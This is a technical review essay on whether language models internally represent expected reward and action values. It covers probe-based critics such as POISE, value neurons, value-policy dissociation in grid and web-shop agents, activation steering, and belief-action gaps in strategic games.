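A language model that answers questions is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Researchers often simplify this by treating the whole response as a single action. If a response y to a prompt x earns a reward R(x, y), such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of the prompt is the average reward over the responses the model might give:

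V(x) = E[R(x, y)]

A maths problem that the model solves in 70 per cent of attempts has a value of 0.7. When a language model acts as an agent, for example by moving through a grid or clicking through a website, Q(s, a) is the expected reward by the end of the task if the model takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy.

Like any state value, V(x) can't help the model choose between answers, but differences in Q can. Researchers have decoded both kinds of value from language models, but there is much less evidence that the models act on either.

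### Predicting the reward on a prompt

When PPO trains a language model, the critic that estimates V(x) is often as large as the model. A popular alternative, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate, so each batch has room for fewer different prompts. POISE, the method introduced in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), instead reads the estimate from the policy's own activations.

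The probe is a ridge regression. For Qwen3-4B, it takes 5,123 numbers as input. Of these, 5,120 are layer-19 activations, averaged separately over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the last ten tokens of the model's reasoning. The other three are averages of the entropy of the model's next-token predictions.

To label the data, the researchers sample K responses to a prompt. The label for each response is the average reward of the others:

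label for response i = (sum of the other K − 1 rewards) / (K − 1)

If five of eight responses are correct, each correct response gets a label of 4/7 and each wrong one gets 5/7. The label leaves out the response's own reward because the probe's input includes activations from that response. If the label included that reward, the probe could lower its error by predicting whether that response is correct, which isn't what V(x) measures.

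Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic the same size as the policy, using four language models and five datasets. Both estimators learned from the same 4,096 examples. The target was the average reward of eight responses to each held-out prompt. The table gives the correlations with that target for two of the models.

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B: critic | Qwen3-4B: probe | GPT-OSS-120B: critic | GPT-OSS-120B: probe |
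|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math (maths) | 0.676 | 0.870 | 0.495 | 0.661 |
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 0.384 | 0.609 | 0.531 | 0.806 |
| AceCoder (coding) | 0.056 | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.623 |
| ToolDial (tool use) | 0.440 | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.836 |
| IF-RLVR (following instructions) | 0.150 | 0.642 | 0.341 | 0.671 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 and the lower average error in 16. On DAPO-Math with Qwen3-4B, its average error was 0.141, compared with 0.262 for the critic. Some error is unavoidable because each value is estimated from only eight responses. If a prompt's true value is 0.5, even an exact prediction would differ from the eight-response mean by about 0.14 on average.

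### What a finished response gives away

The comparison gives the probe an advantage because the critic receives only the prompt, while the probe also receives a finished response and the model's uncertainty while writing it. The small training set probably also suits a linear probe better than a critic with billions of weights. For GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers trained only a small adapter on the critic because they were short of memory.

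A separate test on Qwen3-4B shows how much the response contributes.

| Input to the probe | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt activations | 0.569 | 0.234 |
| Reasoning activations | 0.821 | 0.132 |
| Average entropy | 0.780 | 0.152 |
| Length of the response | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| Prompt, reasoning and entropy together | 0.834 | 0.124 |

In the main comparison on maths problems, the probe's correlation using only the prompt activations is lower than the critic's 0.676. Average entropy alone does better than either, and calculating it requires only the model's output probabilities. Much of the probe's success could therefore come from detecting the model's uncertainty as it wrote.

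The choice of layer also makes little difference. With all the inputs, a probe on layer 1 reaches a correlation of 0.807, compared with 0.834 for layer 19. If the network gradually computed an estimate of its own success, one might expect probes on the middle layers to do much better than one on the first. The entropy inputs may hide such an improvement, since they are the same at every layer.

None of this shows that the policy uses its expected reward, because the probe's best inputs are available only after the model has written its answer.

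### Training with the probe's estimate

In POISE, the training procedure uses the decoded value. It computes a response's advantage as the reward minus a baseline, which is the probe's prediction. For each prompt, the algorithm samples two responses and predicts each one's baseline from the other's activations.

It needs two so that the probe doesn't use the response it is helping to judge. If it did, and the activations revealed whether the answer was right, the probe might predict nearly 1 for a correct answer and nearly 0 for a wrong one. Both advantages would be close to zero, so the model would learn little from either answer.

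The experiments support this. On seven sets of maths competition problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 25.8 per cent before training and 50.1 per cent after training with POISE, but only 40.7 per cent when each response supplied its own baseline. PPO with a full-size critic reached 49.3 per cent. In a broader comparison on 17 benchmarks, POISE scored 58.1 and PPO 57.2 on Qwen3-4B. The margin is small, but POISE did not need the compute-intensive critic.

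Deleting the probe after training wouldn't change the model's answers, as with an ordinary critic. Fitting the probe also doesn't directly alter the model's layers, unlike training the extra value head in phasic policy gradient.

### Units that track expected reward

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value in individual units and tested what happens without them. They give a theoretical motivation based on an idealised policy that balances reward against randomness:

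log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here τ is a temperature, and Q and V are "soft" versions of the usual values that include a bonus for randomness. These probabilities reflect the advantage of every action but, as with any softmax policy, not the overall level of Q. The equation therefore gives a stronger reason to look for differences between actions than to expect V itself. Xu and colleagues present it as motivation rather than proof.

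Researchers trained small nonlinear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then discarded the inputs with the smallest weights. The probes kept most of their accuracy with less than 1 per cent of the units in a layer. These units, which the researchers call value neurons, predicted success before the model had written anything, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one of the models it predicted success better than the units did on both benchmarks.

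Zeroing the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer cut one model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent over four layers. Accuracy was 74.6 per cent after zeroing the same number of random units, and 76.4 per cent after zeroing units important to a probe for the next token. For the second layer, the researchers also tested factual recall. Zeroing the value neurons there lowered maths accuracy by 38.2 points, but raised accuracy on one recall benchmark by 3.6 points and lowered it on another by 3.0.

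These controls make a general disturbance less likely, but the result doesn't show that the model uses an estimate of reward. If the model used a unit to estimate its chance of failing, raising or lowering that unit's activity should affect something more specific than accuracy, such as whether the model checks its work or changes its approach. Maths answers are also longer than factual ones, so a small fault has more chances to make them wrong.

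Xu and colleagues describe their causal evidence as preliminary. They say that probes trained on different responses might select different units, and that the selected units may overlap with units that have unusually large activations. The units don't seem to come from reinforcement learning. The top 1 per cent of units in a base model and in two models fine-tuned from it by reinforcement learning had 28 to 29 per cent of their combined units in common, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance.

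The same team identified "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the expected chance of success from one paragraph of reasoning to the next. When a search procedure used a probe on these neurons to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, three models averaged 72.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.1 per cent for choosing at random. Here too, an outside procedure acts on the decoded value, so the improvement doesn't show what the model does with that value when it writes alone.

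### Decoding which action is better

The difference in value between an agent's available actions is a more relevant target. *Represented but Not Used* decoded this difference from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments.

In the first, the model has to cross a 5 × 5 grid within 24 steps. Obstacles are hidden until the model is next to them, and each prompt lists everything revealed so far. The researchers define the value of a move as minus the shortest remaining distance to the goal, treating unrevealed cells as open. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicts the values of all four moves.

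As a baseline, they used Manhattan distance, the number of steps to the goal if there were no obstacles. In one example, the model is at [1,1], the goal is three cells above it at [1,4], and an obstacle blocks the cell directly above the model.

| Move | Manhattan distance afterwards | Shortest path afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | Blocked |
| Left | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 4 | 4 |
| Down | 4 | 6 |

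Manhattan distance ranks walking into the obstacle first and ranks moving down equal to moving left or right, although moving down makes the detour two steps longer. The probes still ranked moves correctly in states like this. Other probes, which predicted the distance from every cell in the grid, had much lower errors than the baseline on cells that required a detour.

That last comparison is a weak test, because Manhattan distance is wrong by at least two steps on every such cell. A stronger baseline would be a linear probe given the written-out map and the positions of the model and the goal. The activations contain that map in some form, since other probes recovered all 25 cells exactly in 72 to 80 per cent of states. A distance probe might itself be combining those details into distances.

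The grid label also isn't the model's own expected return. The 7B model reached the goal in only 12.6 per cent of runs and moved back and forth in a loop at some point in 81.2 per cent. A cell near the goal has a high value for an agent that walks there efficiently, but perhaps not for one likely to get stuck.

The other environment, WebShop, is a simulated shop where the model has to find a product that matches an instruction and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for its purchase. For each product on the page that the model was likely to click, the researchers forced the click, let the model continue 40 times and averaged the rewards. This average directly estimates Q under the model's own policy. They then trained a linear classifier on the difference between two products' activations to predict which product had the higher estimate. It was right about 80 per cent of the time. The baseline,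 TF-IDF, ranks products by the words they share with the instruction, giving rare words more weight. It was a strong baseline because good products tend to match the instruction.

### When the probe is right and the policy is wrong

The researchers compared the probe's preferred action with the policy's most likely action in the same states.

| Task and model | Policy right | Probe right | Probe right, policy wrong |
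|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% |

The opposite case, where the policy was right and the probe wrong, was rare in the grid (at most 1.8 per cent). It was more frequent in WebShop (8.3 to 12.7 per cent), but still less common than the probe being right and the policy wrong. The researchers call this pattern value-policy dissociation.

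The exact percentages depend on which states the researchers counted. A grid run that goes back and forth between two cells can add the same mistake to the total many times. In WebShop, the researchers sampled the model's next action repeatedly in each state and kept only states where it clicked at least two different products. The model was therefore undecided in many of these states, which may explain why it did little better than chance at choosing between two products. It probably chooses better when one product is clearly right, but those states were less likely to be included.

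### Turning the readout into a different choice

If the policy ignores a correct ranking, strengthening that ranking inside the network might help. The researchers first edited the activations along the probe's direction, using the smallest edit that changed the decoded values by the desired amount in the grid. They measured the steering slope, how fast log π(better action) − log π(worse action) rises as the edit gets stronger. For most layers, this difference hardly rose.

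They then learned a different set of directions, called Natural Value Transport. A probe predicts values from activations, whereas this method predicts how activations change when values change. It finds the matrix B that minimises

Σ wᵢ·‖Δhᵢ − B·Δvᵢ‖² + λ·‖B‖²

where Δvᵢ is a difference in value, Δhᵢ is the accompanying difference in activations, and wᵢ is the weight of that example. To change the values by δv, the researchers add B·δv to the activations.

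In the grid, each example compares two prompts that are identical except that one cell is an obstacle in one and free in the other. In WebShop, it compares two products on the same page. With only one value difference per pair, the solution is

B = Σ wᵢ·Δvᵢ·Δhᵢ / (Σ wᵢ·Δvᵢ² + λ)

This direction is a weighted sum of the differences between better and worse products, with larger value differences counting for more. It therefore resembles the difference between class averages, which Sadeghi and Becker found works better for steering than the direction that gives the best readout.

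Natural Value Transport raised the preference for the better action more consistently, mainly in later layers. The researchers compared it with three edits of the same length:

- An edit along the probe's direction worked in some layers, but not in a consistent pattern across tasks.
- A shuffled version, which broke the link between values and activations, didn't reproduce the late-layer effect consistently.
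- A random direction didn't either.

The probe's direction had some use once the edit was large enough. In WebShop, the original probe edit was the component of the Natural Value Transport edit along the probe's direction, so it was necessarily smaller.

Finally, the researchers used the probe to choose an action at each step, then used Natural Value Transport to push the model towards that action. They tested this on 100 grid maps and on 454 to 671 shopping tasks per model.

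| Task and model | Result without steering | Result with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.14 | 0.30 | 24.2% |
| Grid success, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 16.9% |
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 37.3% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop reward, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

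All six results improved with steering, though GPT-OSS-20B gained only six grid maps out of 100. The table's only comparison is with no steering. Without steering, the 7B model looped on 85 per cent of the grid maps, and a model stuck in a loop may benefit from almost any change of direction. A random edit of the same size would therefore have been a useful control.

When a proposed move led into a known obstacle or off the grid, the grid procedure also replaced it with the valid move that the probe ranked highest, so the probe directly determined the action. If the researchers did this only in the steered runs, it could account for some of the improvement.

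### Whose ranking is it?

These experiments show that a model's activations can support better decisions than the model makes. It is less clear that the model itself ranks the actions and then chooses without using that ranking.

The probe learned from labels that the model never received, which in the grid were the correct distances for 1,200 maps. The model had only its general training and a prompt. The probe is in effect a new output layer trained for the task, so we should expect it to beat the model's original output layer if the activations describe the map well. The model may have represented the obstacles and the goal without comparing the moves.

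None of the three models had learned to act in these environments by reinforcement learning, so the results are a poor guide to trained policies such as the Sokoban agents. Training a model in the grid would tend to make moves that miss the goal less likely, which might close the gap between the probe's accuracy and the policy's. Measuring both at several points during training would test this. Choi and colleagues found that their probe stayed accurate as training changed the policy, but they measured the value of prompts rather than of competing actions.

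Successful steering doesn't prove that the model uses value either. In the grid, the method learned from pairs of prompts that differed by one obstacle, so its edits might give later layers the information that a cell is blocked, rather than that a move has a low value. The researchers acknowledge that changing the prompt in this way may alter more than value. Applying their map probe before and after an edit would show whether the decoded obstacles change. Even an edit that altered only value would show that later layers can respond to value, not that the model normally uses it to choose actions.

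### Acting against a stated belief

Evidence that doesn't depend on a probe would answer the objection that the probe assembled the information itself. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff a model earns in strategic games with what it could have earned by responding optimally to its own belief. Suppose a player earns 1 for guessing an opponent's move and correctly believes the opponent will go left 70 per cent of the time. Always guessing left would earn 0.7 on average, but guessing left half the time would earn only 0.5.

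This comparison involves no edits, so it doesn't matter whether a probe's direction matches the one the network uses. The researchers found a gap both for beliefs decoded from activations and for beliefs the models stated in words. The stated beliefs are stronger evidence because the model produced them without a probe. But they are beliefs about the game rather than values of actions, so the model would still have to work out its best response from them. A closer test for value would be to ask a model which of two actions is better and then check whether it takes that action.

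Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how far an agent's actions depart from its beliefs and preferences. They ran GPT-OSS-20B in a 9 × 9 grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes supplied its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. For its preferences, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices. They looked for values g that made the model's actual moves as probable as possible under

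π(a | s) = exp(g(state after a)) / Σ exp(g(state after a′))

The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the model took, both calculated under the decoded belief. Suppose the decoded belief assigns 80 per cent probability to a state where left has a value of 1 and right has a value of 0, and 20 per cent to a state where these values are reversed. Left then has an expected value of 0.8 and right has 0.2, so the gap is 0.6 if the model chooses right.

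Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in text. The gap improved even though the decoded belief became less accurate, with the probe's accuracy on the model's exact location falling from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent over the same interval.

However, the gap before reasoning is hard to interpret, because the inferred values then predicted only 29.2 per cent of held-out actions, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four moves. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2 per cent. The early gap may be large because the inferred values describe the model's preferences badly, not because the model acts against them. The values are also inferred from the model's own choices, so they aren't independent evidence that it represents expected reward.

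Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the choice develops by interrupting the reasoning and forcing the model to pick a move. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the forced move followed the transplanted text. Editing activations during reasoning gave them only limited control.

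A model that reasons before acting may therefore compare the possible actions largely in the text it writes before choosing one. The value probes in *Represented but Not Used* read GPT-OSS-20B's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. A mismatch between the probed values and the final action could mean that the model lost or overrode a good early ranking as it reasoned, or that it had not yet ranked the actions when the prompt ended.
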